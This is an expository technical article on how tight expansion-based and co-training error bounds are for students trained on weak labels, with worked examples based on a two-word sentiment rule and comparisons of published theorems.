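# How tight are expansion-based error bounds for students trained on weak labels?

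## What the bounds relate, and the accounting they share

In weak supervision, a machine-learning model (the student) learns from the labels of an error-prone source (the supervisor), such as a hand-written rule or another model. Papers also call the supervisor a "teacher" or "pseudolabeler". The student often ends up more accurate than the supervisor, though one would expect a capable student to learn the supervisor's mistakes too. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) trace this observation back at least to work on model compression from 2006. The effect takes its current name from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in which Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner and colleagues (2023) found it widely when they trained strong language models on the outputs of weaker ones.

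Several theorems are meant to explain the effect through the shape of the data. They set an upper limit on the student's true error using the supervisor's error rate and an expansion constant, which measures how far sets of examples extend into their surroundings. Such a limit is useful only if it is low and real data meet its conditions. The theorems differ a good deal on both counts, but they share one piece of accounting, which makes most of their differences easier to see.

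### A two-word supervisor

Lang and colleagues use an example that is small enough to hold in the head. The task is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The supervisor is a rule: a review that contains "incredible" is positive, a review that contains "horrible" is negative, and a review with neither word gets no label. (Assume that the two words never occur together.)

In an invented example, 1,000 truly positive reviews each contain one of the two words. 800 contain "incredible" and 200 contain "horrible", as in "a horrible crime, brilliantly filmed". The supervisor error rate, α, is the share of labelled examples that the supervisor gets wrong, here 0.2. The theorems usually work within one true class like this, because classes can differ in how often the supervisor errs and in how their examples are connected.

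A student now trains on the rule's labels. Its disagreement, d, is the share of labelled examples on which its output differs from the rule's label. Training lowers d. Measuring d over the whole labelled set requires no true labels, but measuring it within one class requires knowing which examples belong to that class. We mainly want to know the student's error against the true labels, which we can't observe directly without those labels.

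Two more notions, consistency and expansion, connect d to that error. Both depend on the neighbourhood of an input, which is the set of inputs that count as close variants of it, such as paraphrases of a review or crops and recolourings of an image. A student is consistent at an input if it gives the same label throughout the neighbourhood. A distribution expands if sets of examples have sufficiently large neighbourhoods, and the precise meaning of "sufficiently large" differs between theorems.

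All of these shares refer to the underlying distribution, not to the training sample. This matters for expansion because a training set can look as if it has no neighbourhoods even when the distribution has them. In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched the full output range of an image generator and found correctly classified neighbours close to misclassified images; the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 were much further away. The theorems relate true error to disagreement on the distribution, and standard sampling arguments connect the sample to the distribution.

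### Why the errors are not noise

Lang and colleagues treat both the true label and the supervisor's label as fixed functions of the input. The supervisor's errors are therefore not random, and a review that it mislabels would get the same wrong label every time.

If a random fifth of the correct labels were flipped instead, the flips would be unrelated to the words of the reviews, so no student could predict them. The classifier that agreed best with the noisy labels would be the one that gives the correct labels, with a disagreement of 0.2, and a student with enough data would correct the errors. Under the two-word rule, the classifier that agrees best with the labels is the rule itself, with a disagreement of 0, and more data only makes the rule easier to find.

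Imitation of supervisor mistakes is a practical danger, and Burns and colleagues list it as one of two phenomena to study if weak-to-strong training is to be trusted. Consider a rule that labels texts by the words "incredible" and "horrible". A bag-of-words student, which adds up one weight per word, can fit these labels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, but it then learns nothing beyond the rule. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns a text into a vector. The classifier could not fit the rule's labels exactly, and it did better than the rule on one of the two classes. The outcome therefore depends on what the student can represent and how it trains, and a theorem that leaves these out cannot account for it.

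Fixed errors also rule out the usual noise models, in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the class or on how close the input is to the boundary. Even a model that lets the chance vary by input fits badly, since the chance is either 0 or 1 for any given review. Some earlier work on rule-based supervision assumes that the true label is independent of the text once the supervisor's label is known. Lang and colleagues point out that training a student would then be pointless, because the supervisor's label would already carry everything the text reveals about the true label.

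### Corrected and spoiled examples

Every labelled example falls into one of a few groups, depending on who is right. Where the supervisor is wrong and the student is right, the student has corrected an example; write κ for the share of such examples, the corrected mass. Where the supervisor is right and the student is wrong, the student has spoiled one; write σ for that share. The student's mistakes are then the examples it spoiled plus the supervisor errors it failed to correct:

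err(student) = σ + (α − κ)

Disagreement contains both the corrected and the spoiled examples. With two classes it contains nothing else, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same answer. So d = σ + κ, and replacing σ by d − κ gives

err(student) = d + α − 2κ

With three or more classes there is one further possibility: the rule says "negative", the truth is "positive", and the student says "neutral". The student has swapped one wrong label for another, which adds to the disagreement and corrects nothing. If τ is the share of such swaps, then d = σ + κ + τ and the error is d + α − 2κ − τ. Since τ cannot be negative,

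err(student) ≤ d + α − 2κ

holds for any number of classes, with equality for two. Lang and colleagues use the same division in an appendix, where they split the student's mistakes into copied errors, swapped errors and spoiled examples.

With κ = 0 this is the triangle inequality, err ≤ d + α, which needs no assumptions about the data. It is the baseline for everything that follows, but a poor one. Its value is never below α, so it cannot prove that the student is more accurate than the supervisor, however much the student is trained.

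The student beats the supervisor exactly when κ exceeds σ, that is, when it corrects more examples than it spoils. Neither α nor d determines whether κ exceeds σ. The table shows five possible students of the two-word rule on the 1,000 positive reviews.

| Student | Corrected | Spoiled | d | True error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
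| Mostly corrects | 120 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Breaks even | 75 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mostly spoils | 30 | 120 | 0.15 | 0.29 | −0.45 |
| Perfect | 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |

Three of these students disagree with the rule equally often, but their true errors range from 0.11 to 0.29. The perfect student disagrees with the rule more than any of the others. In general, α and d restrict the true error only to the range from |d − α| to d + α. For a two-class student, the corrected mass determines where in that range the error falls.

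The last column gives the share of the gap closed, which is one minus the student's error divided by the supervisor's error, or (κ − σ)/α. It is 1 for a student that makes no errors, 0 for one that only matches the supervisor, and negative for one that does worse. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the more familiar "performance gap recovered", which uses a strong model trained on true labels as its ceiling, whereas the share of the gap closed uses zero error. A student that imitates its supervisor exactly, including its errors, scores 0 on either measure, as the research group EleutherAI notes for performance gap recovered.

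The same accounting works on real results. Lang and colleagues ran the two-word rule on IMDb film reviews, with the SentenceBERT student. For truly negative reviews they report α = 0.11, d = 0.12 and a true error of 0.04. The identity then gives κ = 0.095 and σ = 0.025: out of every 1,000 labelled reviews the student corrected about 95 of the rule's 110 mistakes and spoiled about 25 reviews that the rule had right. For truly positive reviews the figures are α = 0.33, d = 0.29 and a true error of 0.35, so the student corrected about 135 per 1,000 and spoiled about 155. It did plenty of correcting there too. It lost because it spoiled slightly more. (The published values of d and of the true error are each the worst of five training runs, so the split is approximate.)

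Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, similarly find that the supervisor's error does not determine the student's, in their case under squared error and for students that learn by a linear method. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the large part of the supervisors' error lies in a direction that the student can represent.

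A theorem about correction therefore has to give a lower bound on κ. If κ is at least k, the student's error is at most d + α − 2k. With two classes the converse also holds, so for given d and α, any upper bound on the student's error gives a lower bound on κ. The bound shows that the student makes fewer errors than its weak labels only if k exceeds d/2.

### How expansion and consistency force corrections

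So far, nothing rules out a student with κ = 0. A student that copies the rule exactly has κ = 0 and minimises the training objective. The theorems exclude this student by requiring consistency.

The supervisor's rule wrongly labels "a horrible crime, brilliantly filmed" as negative, but correctly labels one paraphrase, "an appalling crime, filmed with incredible skill", as positive. If the student copies the error on the original and is consistent, it must also label the paraphrase negative. Copying the error therefore makes the student disagree with the supervisor on an example that the supervisor had right.

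A single pair of reviews cannot show whether a consistent student copies the rule's error or corrects it, since a student that answers "positive" on both also disagrees with the rule once. Expansion makes the correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the kept errors, so keeping errors adds more disagreement than correcting them. If any sizeable group of wrongly labelled reviews has at least one and a half times as many correctly labelled neighbours, a consistent student that keeps 100 of the rule's 200 errors also gets at least 150 correctly labelled reviews wrong. Together with the 100 errors it corrects, this makes d at least 0.25. A student that corrects all 200 errors and adds none has d = 0.20. So if training has brought a consistent student's disagreement down to 0.20, it cannot have kept 100 of the errors. Low disagreement by itself would suggest copying, but combined with expansion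 and consistency it is evidence of correction.

Wei and colleagues build their proof on this argument and add a penalty for inconsistency to the training objective. Lang and colleagues also argue in the opposite direction. They start from correctly labelled reviews that the student gets right, and infer that it also gets some of their wrongly labelled neighbours right. This gives a lower bound on κ directly. For example, if the constant in their condition is 0.5, and the student is right and consistent on 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, it must correct at least 45% of the wrongly labelled ones.

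Both arguments require consistency and expansion. Without consistency, the student can copy the rule exactly, and even a consistent student can keep the rule's errors if expansion fails. For example, a faithful paraphrase of a glowing review keeps the film's title, so if the title contains "Horrible", the rule mislabels the paraphrase too, and the review has no correctly labelled neighbour to conflict with the error. The paraphrases must also preserve the true label. Where a small change of wording turns a positive review into a negative one, consistency itself produces errors. The bounds include slack terms for these errors, which remain even when the supervisor's contribution is small.

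### Three senses of "vacuous"

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees nothing useful, but that can happen in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

An error bound may be no better than guessing. Lang and colleagues apply Fu and colleagues' 2020 bound for rule-based supervision to the two-word example, with equal class sizes and equal error rates. On labelled reviews, the bound is 4α(1 − α). At α = 0.2 it is 0.64, which is higher than the 0.5 error of a coin flip.

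The bound may be lower than the error from guessing but no lower than α, the error of the labels the student started from. The same formula at α = 0.1 gives 0.36, which is better than guessing but more than three times α. The right baseline is α on examples the supervisor labelled, and guessing on those it left unlabelled, where there is no supervisor error to compare with. A bound above α isn't necessarily loose, though. For the truly positive IMDb reviews, the bound of Lang and colleagues is 0.37, close to the student's actual error of 0.35, which was itself higher than the supervisor's error of 0.33.

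A bound also gives no guarantee if its preconditions fail. The pseudolabel theorem of Wei and colleagues requires the supervisor to be wrong on less than a third of each class. The direct way to extend the theorem to rules that abstain is to count unlabelled reviews as supervisor errors. The theorem then does not apply if the rule labels less than two thirds of the reviews, and a rule that depends on two words will rarely label that many. This failure is the easiest to overlook because one can still put the constants into the formula and get a number.

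### The letter c

Both groups call their expansion constant c, but the two constants are on different scales. In Wei and colleagues, c is a growth factor within one class. A small set together with its neighbours must have at least c times the set's mass, where c is above 1 in general and above 3 for their pseudolabel theorem. In Lang and colleagues, c compares shares of two different sets, such as the wrongly and the correctly labelled examples of one class, and it is at most 1 in the bounds considered here. Below, c_W is Wei and colleagues' constant and c_L is Lang and colleagues' constant.

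In the example of 1,000 reviews, the same expansion gives a different number on each scale. Suppose that 20 of the 200 wrongly labelled reviews have 40 neighbours among the 800 correctly labelled ones. On the between-set scale, the constant c_L is 0.5, because a tenth of one set reaches a twentieth of the other. In plain counts, 20 reviews reach 40, a factor of 2. Lang and colleagues convert the constant to this factor by multiplying it by (1 − α)/α, which is 4 here. On the within-class scale, the factor is 3, because the original 20 belong to their own neighbourhood and the set grows from 20 to 60. Since (1 − α)/α rises as α falls, the same c_L means stronger growth when the supervisor makes fewer errors.

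Expansion also depends on direction. For IMDb reviews whose true label is negative, Lang and colleagues measured an expansion of 0.85 from the correctly labelled examples to the wrongly labelled ones, and 0.17 in the opposite direction.

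## The exact case: a supervisor and student that see independent views

Most theorems give only a lower bound on the corrected mass κ. Its exact value can be calculated by multiplying probabilities when the supervisor and student use different parts of each example and those parts are independent given the true class.

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), Blum and Mitchell introduced this setting for classifying web pages. Each page has two views: the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. They assume that we could classify a page from either view alone, given enough labels. They also assume that the views are independent given the class. Once we know that a page is the home page of a university course, the words in its incoming links don't help us predict the words on the page.

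The supervisor can then be a crude rule about one view, for instance that a page containing the word "handouts" is a course home page. The student sees only the link text and trains on the rule's labels. (In full co-training the models then swap roles and repeat, but the bound concerns a single step.)

### From disagreement to true error

Suppose a supervisor labels 800 of 1,000 course home pages correctly and 200 wrongly, so α = 0.2, and the student's true error is 0.1. Since the student's view is independent of the supervisor's, the student errs equally often whether the supervisor was right or wrong. It mislabels 80 of the 800 pages the supervisor got right and correctly labels 180 of the 200 the supervisor got wrong. With two classes, these are all the pages on which they disagree, so the disagreement d is 260 out of 1,000, or 0.26.

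Now write e for the student's error on the class. The spoiled share is σ = (1 − α)e and the corrected mass is κ = α(1 − e), so

d = (1 − α)e + α(1 − e) = α + e(1 − 2α)

and, for α below one half,

err(student) = (d − α)/(1 − 2α)

In the example this is 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, the correct value. Blum and Mitchell's own theorem is about which kinds of classifier can be learned in this setting and doesn't include this formula. Lang and colleagues restate the result as an upper bound on the student's error. With two classes the bound is exact, because the derivation discards nothing.

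With more classes it becomes an inequality, because d also includes the swapped share τ. The disagreement is then α + e(1 − 2α) + τ, and since we usually don't know τ, we can only drop it:

err(student) ≤ (d − α)/(1 − 2α)

The bound can be considerably higher than the student's true error. In an example with ten classes, the supervisor's error α is 0.3, the student's error is 0.1, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels. Both are wrong on 3% of examples, and on eight ninths of those they give different wrong answers. The disagreement rate d is then about 0.367 and the bound is 0.167, two thirds above the true error.

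The same limit holds for examples that the supervisor left unlabelled. Whether the supervisor labels a page depends only on the supervisor's view, so within a class the labelled pages are a fair sample of what the student sees. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022) points out that a keyword rule normally yields a biased training set, since the set contains only texts with the keywords, and uses independent views as a special case that avoids this bias. In its motivating example, rules applied to the radiologist's note provide the labels, and the student learns to classify the X-ray.

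### Why the student cannot copy the errors

An exact copy of the two-word rule had a disagreement of 0, but here no student's disagreement d can be below α, because d = α + e(1 − 2α) and the true error e is not negative. A student with d = α has zero true error, and this holds for any number of classes.

The supervisor's errors are still fixed, but the student never sees the page, and within a class the page's links are independent of whether it contains the word "handouts". The errors therefore look like random flips to the student. Blum and Mitchell's proof relies on treating the supervisor's labels as randomly corrupted labels for the other view, so that known results on learning from random noise apply.

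Their version also covers supervisors that are wrong more than half the time on one class, as long as the error rates on the two classes add up to less than 1. Suppose the "handouts" rule misses 60% of course pages and wrongly marks 10% of other pages, and the classes are equally large. Choosing the student that disagrees least with the rule now fails, because a student that calls everything "other" disagrees on 25% of pages, while a perfect student disagrees on 35%. Blum and Mitchell fix this by adding noise. If we flip a random third of the rule's "other" labels to "course", the rule becomes wrong on 40% of each class, and the perfect student again disagrees least.

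### The factor 1/(1 − 2α)

A perfect two-class student has d = α, and a student that is wrong on every example has d = 1 − α. True error from 0 to 1 therefore maps to an interval of disagreement only 1 − 2α wide. At α = 0.45, this interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55, so each percentage point of disagreement above the minimum corresponds to ten points of true error.

| α | 1/(1 − 2α) | True error at d = α + 0.01 | True error at d = α + 0.04 | Share of the gap closed at d = α + 0.04 |
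|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 2.5 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The share of the gap closed can rise or fall as the supervisor gets worse. The student beats its supervisor as long as its excess disagreement, d − α, stays below α(1 − 2α). This margin is 0.08 at α = 0.1, peaks at 0.125 at α = 0.25, and falls to 0.045 at α = 0.45. A very good supervisor leaves few errors to correct, and although a very bad one leaves many, even a small excess disagreement is then enough to cancel the student's gain.

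### Training on a finite sample

With unlimited data and a perfect search over students, the student would reach d = α and make no errors, so the factor 1/(1 − 2α) would not matter. A student trained on a finite sample ends up somewhat above this minimum disagreement, and the factor determines how much true error results. In the usual sampling arguments, the excess disagreement shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed for a given true error grows with 1/(1 − 2α)². Going from α = 0.1 to α = 0.45 multiplies that number by 64. The same factor appears in Blum and Mitchell's analysis, where the learner's running time is polynomial in 1 divided by (1 minus the sum of the two error rates), which is 1/(1 − 2α) when the rates are equal.

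The relation also applies to students above the minimum, which is useful because, as Lang and colleagues note, standard learning guarantees cannot ensure that training on a finite sample finds an exact minimiser. For comparison, Lang and colleagues restate a version of Wei and colleagues' theorem, which in this setting covers only students with d = α.

The need for more examples can also make it worthwhile to throw labels away. If discarding the least trustworthy labels lowers α from 0.3 to 0.2, then 1 − 2α rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and by the inverse-square rule 44% of the original number of examples will do as well as all of them did. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* derives a trade-off of this kind between the number of labels and their accuracy, assuming independent views. Its experiments mostly lack such views, but selection helped there too. Keeping only examples whose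 weak label agreed with those of similar examples raised mean accuracy in 61 of 70 combinations of text dataset, student and method of merging the rules. (The share of examples to keep was tuned on correctly labelled data.)

Checking a trained student is harder than training it, because we also have to estimate d. With 10,000 examples of one class, the standard error of d near its minimum is about 0.003 at α = 0.1 and 0.005 at α = 0.45. After multiplication, the uncertainty in the true error is about 0.004 and 0.05, respectively. An error in α matters about as much, and we can't measure α without true labels.

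Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, avoid this last problem. They observe that Blum and Mitchell gave no bound on the error in terms of measurable quantities. They keep the independence assumption but group examples by the supervisor's label instead of the true class, so measuring the disagreement within a group, d′, requires no true labels. Sampling terms aside, the student's error on the matching class is at most d′/(1 − 2d′), provided that d′ is below one half. A few true labels are still needed to tell which group belongs to which class. Their bound no longer subtracts α, so it can exceed the supervisor's own error rate even when the student makes no mistakes. For example, if 20% of the labels in a group are wrong, a perfect student has d′ = 0.2 and the bound is 0.33.

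### Independence as perfect expansion

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues derive the relation from their expansion theorem by using an unusual neighbourhood, in which two examples are neighbours if they are identical in the student's view. All pages with the same link text are then neighbours, however different the pages themselves are.

The student sees only the link text, so it must give the same label throughout a neighbourhood, and the inconsistent share ρ is 0.

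Expansion follows from independence. Suppose the student is right on 90% of the correctly labelled course pages. The link texts on those pages make up 90% of the link texts on course pages, weighted by frequency. Under independence, the wrongly labelled course pages have link texts from the same distribution, so 90% of these wrongly labelled pages have a neighbour among the pages the student gets right. The two shares are equal, so the between-set constant c_L is 1. The same reasoning works for any share, however small, so the minimum set size q is 0.

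The student in this example therefore corrects 90% of the supervisor's errors, twice what c_L = 0.5 would guarantee. Here again κ = α(1 − e), and the general bound of Lang and colleagues reduces to (d − α)/(1 − 2α).

### How strong the assumption is

Blum and Mitchell call independence a "somewhat plausible" starting point, because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they add that their theorem shows why it is "not really so plausible after all". If we draw a line between every page text and link text that occur together, then under independence each text found on course pages is connected to each link text found on links to course pages. The drawing therefore has two separate pieces, one for each class. Enough unlabelled pages would reveal the whole classification except for which class is which, and few real problems are that easy.

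Independence might also fail on web pages. For example, the page of a small graduate seminar may both lack the word "handouts" and attract oddly worded links. The student then tends to err where the supervisor errs, and the formula gives too low a value.

The IMDb results of Lang and colleagues show how large this effect can be when supervisor and student read the same text. On truly negative reviews, the formula gives an error of 0.013, about a third of the actual 0.04. The student was wrong on about 3% of the reviews that the rule labeled correctly and about 14% of those it labeled incorrectly, whereas independence requires equal rates. On truly positive reviews, d was below α, which independence rules out, and the formula gives a negative error. Nobody claimed that these views were independent, but the example shows that the relation is no longer an upper bound without independence.

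Students can still improve on their labels when the views are not independent. In *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models*, Lang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) trained a smaller language model on labels from a larger one, using views that they describe as highly dependent. The trained models often outperformed the labels. Such results lack the exact relation that holds under independence.

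Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, replaced independence with a much weaker condition. Each view has a model that confidently marks some positive examples and leaves the rest unmarked. The share of positives that exactly one model marks must be at least some fixed fraction of the share that both mark or the share that neither marks, whichever is smaller. Under this condition, each cluster of page texts may occur with as few as three clusters of link texts, as long as the clusters are well connected overall. Labels must then spread from cluster to cluster over many rounds, whereas one round is enough under independence. The theorem also requires models that are never "confident but wrong", so there are no supervisor errors to correct. For imperfect models, the paper gives only a heuristic analysis and simulations.

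## Bounds that do not grow with the supervisor's error rate

With independent views and unlimited data, a student can learn the true labels from a supervisor that is wrong on 45% of examples. Two theorems that assume expansion reach a similar conclusion. They bound the student's error in terms of the separation error μ, the share of examples with an allowed variant on the other side of a true class boundary. Neither bound contains the supervisor's error rate α, whereas the pseudolabel theorem of Wei and colleagues has a term proportional to it.

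### Sorting without labels

The first theorem, also by Wei and colleagues, involves no supervisor. The student is trained only on unlabelled reviews, which it sorts into a given number of classes as consistently as it can. The inconsistent share ρ is the share of reviews for which the student gives at least one variant a different label from the review itself. Two reviews are neighbours if they share a variant.

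A student that calls every review positive is perfectly consistent, so the theorem needs a condition that excludes it. Each predicted class must have a share of the data above max{2/(c_W − 1), 2} × ρ, and each true class must pass the same test with μ in place of ρ. Every set of up to half a class must also grow by the factor c_W, which can be any number above 1, or else reach the whole class. The most consistent student that meets the size condition then satisfies

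err(student) ≤ max{c_W/(c_W − 1), 2} × μ

This is the error after the best renaming of the classes, because without labels nobody can tell which pile holds the positive reviews.

The true labelling passes the size test and is inconsistent on less than μ of the examples, so the most consistent student also has ρ below μ. The size condition also guarantees that each predicted class holds the majority of the consistent reviews of exactly one true class, so each predicted class can be named after that true class. The consistent reviews outside these majorities form a minority with share m. If a minority review has a consistent neighbour in the same true class, the two have a variant in common and therefore the same label, so the neighbour is in the minority too. Any new reviews that the minority reaches must therefore be inconsistent. For c_W up to 2, the minority reaches at least (c_W − 1)m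 new reviews, and only a share ρ of reviews is inconsistent, so m ≤ ρ/(c_W − 1). The inconsistent reviews may all be wrong as well, and adding them gives an error bound of ρ × c_W/(c_W − 1).

The floor of 2 comes from sets that already fill half a class and so can at most double, but the theorem's conditions make it unnecessary. Every true class is larger than 2μ, so its other half is larger than μ, and the minority can't have reached all of that half through inconsistent reviews alone. Without the floor, the factor would fall towards 1 as c_W grows.

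This rarely matters, though, because c_W = 2 means that the neighbourhood of any half of a class is the entire class. If a class has a Gaussian distribution and neighbours lie within a fixed distance, the neighbourhood of one half never includes the far tail of the other, so c_W stays below 2. In Wei and colleagues' Gaussian example, c_W is 1.5, which makes the factor 3. The size condition then requires every class to be larger than 4μ. With 1,000 equally large classes, μ would have to be below 0.00025.

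A supervisor could supply the missing class names. If the student has sorted the reviews almost perfectly into two piles, a majority vote of the supervisor's labels in each pile names both correctly, even if the supervisor is wrong on 40% of each class. Wei and colleagues remark that they could prove similar guarantees for students trained on a supervisor's labels if they required the same expansion and a highly consistent student. Their pseudolabel theorem requires less expansion and less consistency, so its bound depends on α.

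### A lead in every group

Expansion across a whole class is a strong assumption, since a class may consist of separate subpopulations, such as the breeds within the class "dog". In *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021) divide the data into groups that each have a single true label, and assume expansion only within each group.

In this setting, the supervisor labels a source distribution, and the student's error is measured on a different target distribution. For example, a source group of poodles eating dog food might correspond to a target group of Labradors eating meat. The supervisor may be wrong on the entire target, but in every source group, the share of examples it labels correctly must exceed the share it gives any other label by at least γ. Even a poor supervisor can meet this condition when there are many classes. If it labels 40%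 of a group correctly and spreads its errors evenly over nine other labels, the difference is 0.33. A second constant, r, limits how many times larger a group's share can be in the target than in the source. If motorcycles make up half of the source and 90% of the target, r is at least 1.8.

The student minimises its disagreement with the supervisor on the source, subject to ρ ≤ μ on an equal mixture of both distributions. If every set of up to half of a group, source and target parts together, grows by the factor c_W, then

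err(student on target) ≤ max{(c_W + 1)/(c_W − 1), 3} × 8rμ/γ

When the source and target distributions are the same, as in ordinary weak supervision, r is 1 and the more general version of the theorem has a 4 in place of the 8.

The paper also has a version for data with small pockets that do not expand. It requires growth only from sets that have a share of at least q and fill no more than half of any group. Each such set must gain at least μ or its own size, whichever is smaller. The lemmas then give an error of at most (2 max{q, μ} + μ) × 8r/γ. The theorem as printed has an extra factor of μ that appears in neither the lemmas nor the finite-sample version. With that factor, the bound would vanish as μ goes to 0, whereas the lemmas leave 16rq/γ. The error need not vanish, because a student can mislabel an isolated pocket without any inconsistency.

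Cai and colleagues tested transfer between distributions on images from 30 broad categories, with different subcategories in the source and the target. A model trained only on the source had a 43% error rate on the target, and training with FixMatch, a consistency method, reduced this to 27%, a relative reduction of 37%. The source labels were correct, so the result is evidence that labels can spread to new subcategories, but it doesn't test whether training corrects wrong labels.

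### Five genres of film review

The condition on the lead is easiest to see with a perfectly consistent student. Suppose the 1,000 positive reviews come from five genres of 200 each. Paraphrases connect reviews within a genre but not across genres, and almost no paraphrase changes the true label. A consistent student must then give all the reviews in a genre the same label, and it picks the one that disagrees least with the supervisor.

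The table compares two supervisors with α = 0.2. The first errs equally often in every genre. The second is better on four genres but mislabels most horror reviews, perhaps because fans use "horrible" as praise.

| Genre | Wrong labels, even supervisor | Student's mistakes | Wrong labels, uneven supervisor | Student's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Drama | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
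| Documentary | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Western | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Horror | 40 | 0 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 200 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The student of the even supervisor corrects all of the supervisor's errors. The student of the uneven one corrects 80 errors in the first four genres but mislabels the 80 horror reviews that the supervisor labeled correctly, so it makes as many errors as the supervisor. It calls horror reviews negative because that disagrees with only 80 labels, while calling them positive would disagree with 120. More data can't help, because this student already fits the labels better than the correct answers do.

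If paraphrases also connected the genres well enough for the whole class to expand, a consistent student would have to give all 1,000 reviews the same label. The uneven supervisor is right on 800 of them, so its student would correct the other 200 too. Smaller groups make expansion easier to satisfy, but they make it harder for correct labels to outnumber wrong ones in every group, because correct labels in one group can no longer offset errors in another.

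### From formula to precondition

Cai and colleagues stress that the student's error goes to zero with μ "regardless of the error" of the supervisor. That is true as long as the lead is positive in every group. Suppose the uneven supervisor mislabels 98 of the 200 horror reviews and the other genres stay as they are. The student then makes no mistakes. With four more wrong labels, it gets all 200 horror reviews wrong, an error of 0.20 against the supervisor's 0.182. A bound proportional to α would barely change between the two cases, but this bound no longer applies in the second because the lead in horror is not positive.

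This precondition is easy to miss in the formula's short form. Cai and colleagues abbreviate the bound to O(μ/(c − 1)) on their conference slides, which omits both γ and r. The supervisor's average accuracy doesn't show whether the precondition holds, since both supervisors in the table score 80%. Checking it would require knowing what the groups are and having true labels from each.

*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves a similar threshold result without assuming expansion. For a family of distributions that extends the Gaussian mixture, self-training can come arbitrarily close to the best possible error whenever the supervisor's overall error is below a universal constant.

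Uneven errors are a realistic worry. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study data with a minority group, such as cows photographed away from pasture. In their linear regression model, a student with enough weak labels always improves on its supervisor if the minority group makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data and the student's. If the two shares differ, the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows. Here too, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited weak labels, although the proof doesn't use expansion or a lead.

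### Why a small lead is expensive

With μ above zero, the bound deteriorates before the lead reaches zero, in proportion to 1/γ. To see why, take the case of a single distribution and let b be the share of examples on which the student departs from its own main label for the group. The argument from expansion limits b to max{(c_W + 1)/(c_W − 1), 3} × μ. (The numerator is c_W + 1 rather than c_W because, with three or more labels, the exceptions can fill more than half of a group. The proof splits them into two sets and applies expansion to each.)

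Let w be the total share of groups whose main label is wrong. A student that gave such a group its wrong label throughout would disagree with the supervisor more often than the truth does, by at least γ times the group's share. Each exception can reduce the disagreement by at most one example. Over all groups, then,

d ≥ α + γw − b

The true labelling satisfies the consistency limit and has disagreement α, so the best-fitting student has d ≤ α and w ≤ b/γ. Its total error is at most w + b, which is at most b(1 + 1/γ). Cai and colleagues get 4b/γ because they split off the groups with unusually high disagreement and bound the two parts separately. Adding w and b directly gives a bound 2 to 4 times smaller.

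With two labels and the same error rate in every group, the lead γ is 1 − 2α. If the student makes no exceptions, the inequality becomes the equality w = (d − α)/(1 − 2α), which is the formula for independent views.

A better proof could not remove the factor 1/γ entirely. Suppose a group of positive reviews makes up 5% of the data, the supervisor has a lead of 0.2 on it, and all the unavoidable inconsistency lies on its border with a group of negative reviews. Calling the whole group negative removes that inconsistency and raises disagreement with the supervisor by 0.01. The student can then be inconsistent elsewhere by the same amount, which lets it copy a cluster of the supervisor's errors. If that cluster makes up 1.5% of the data, a student that mislabels the group and copies the cluster fits the supervisor's labels better than the true labels do. If the lead were half as large, mislabeling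 a group twice as large would raise disagreement by the same 0.01.

### Both bounds at μ = 0.01

The table assumes a single distribution. With two labels, a lead of 0.6 means the supervisor is wrong on 20% of every group, and a lead of 0.2 means it is wrong on 40%.

| c_W | Wei and colleagues | Smallest class must exceed | Cai and colleagues, γ = 0.6 | Cai and colleagues, γ = 0.2 | b(1 + 1/γ), γ = 0.6 |
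|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 4.20 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

At c_W = 1.5 and α = 0.2, the bound of Wei and colleagues would close 85% of the gap, provided that something names the classes correctly. The published bound of Cai and colleagues is 0.33, well above α. At this c_W and μ, it cannot prove an improvement for any two-label supervisor with equal error rates across groups, because that would require α(1 − 2α) to exceed 0.20, and its maximum is 0.125. Much of this weakness comes from the proof. The direct sum gives 0.13, and removing the split into two sets, which is unnecessary with only two labels, lowers the bound to 0.08, which would close 60% of the gap. Part of the remaining difference arises because Cai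 and colleagues set no minimum group size, and small groups can flip as a whole.

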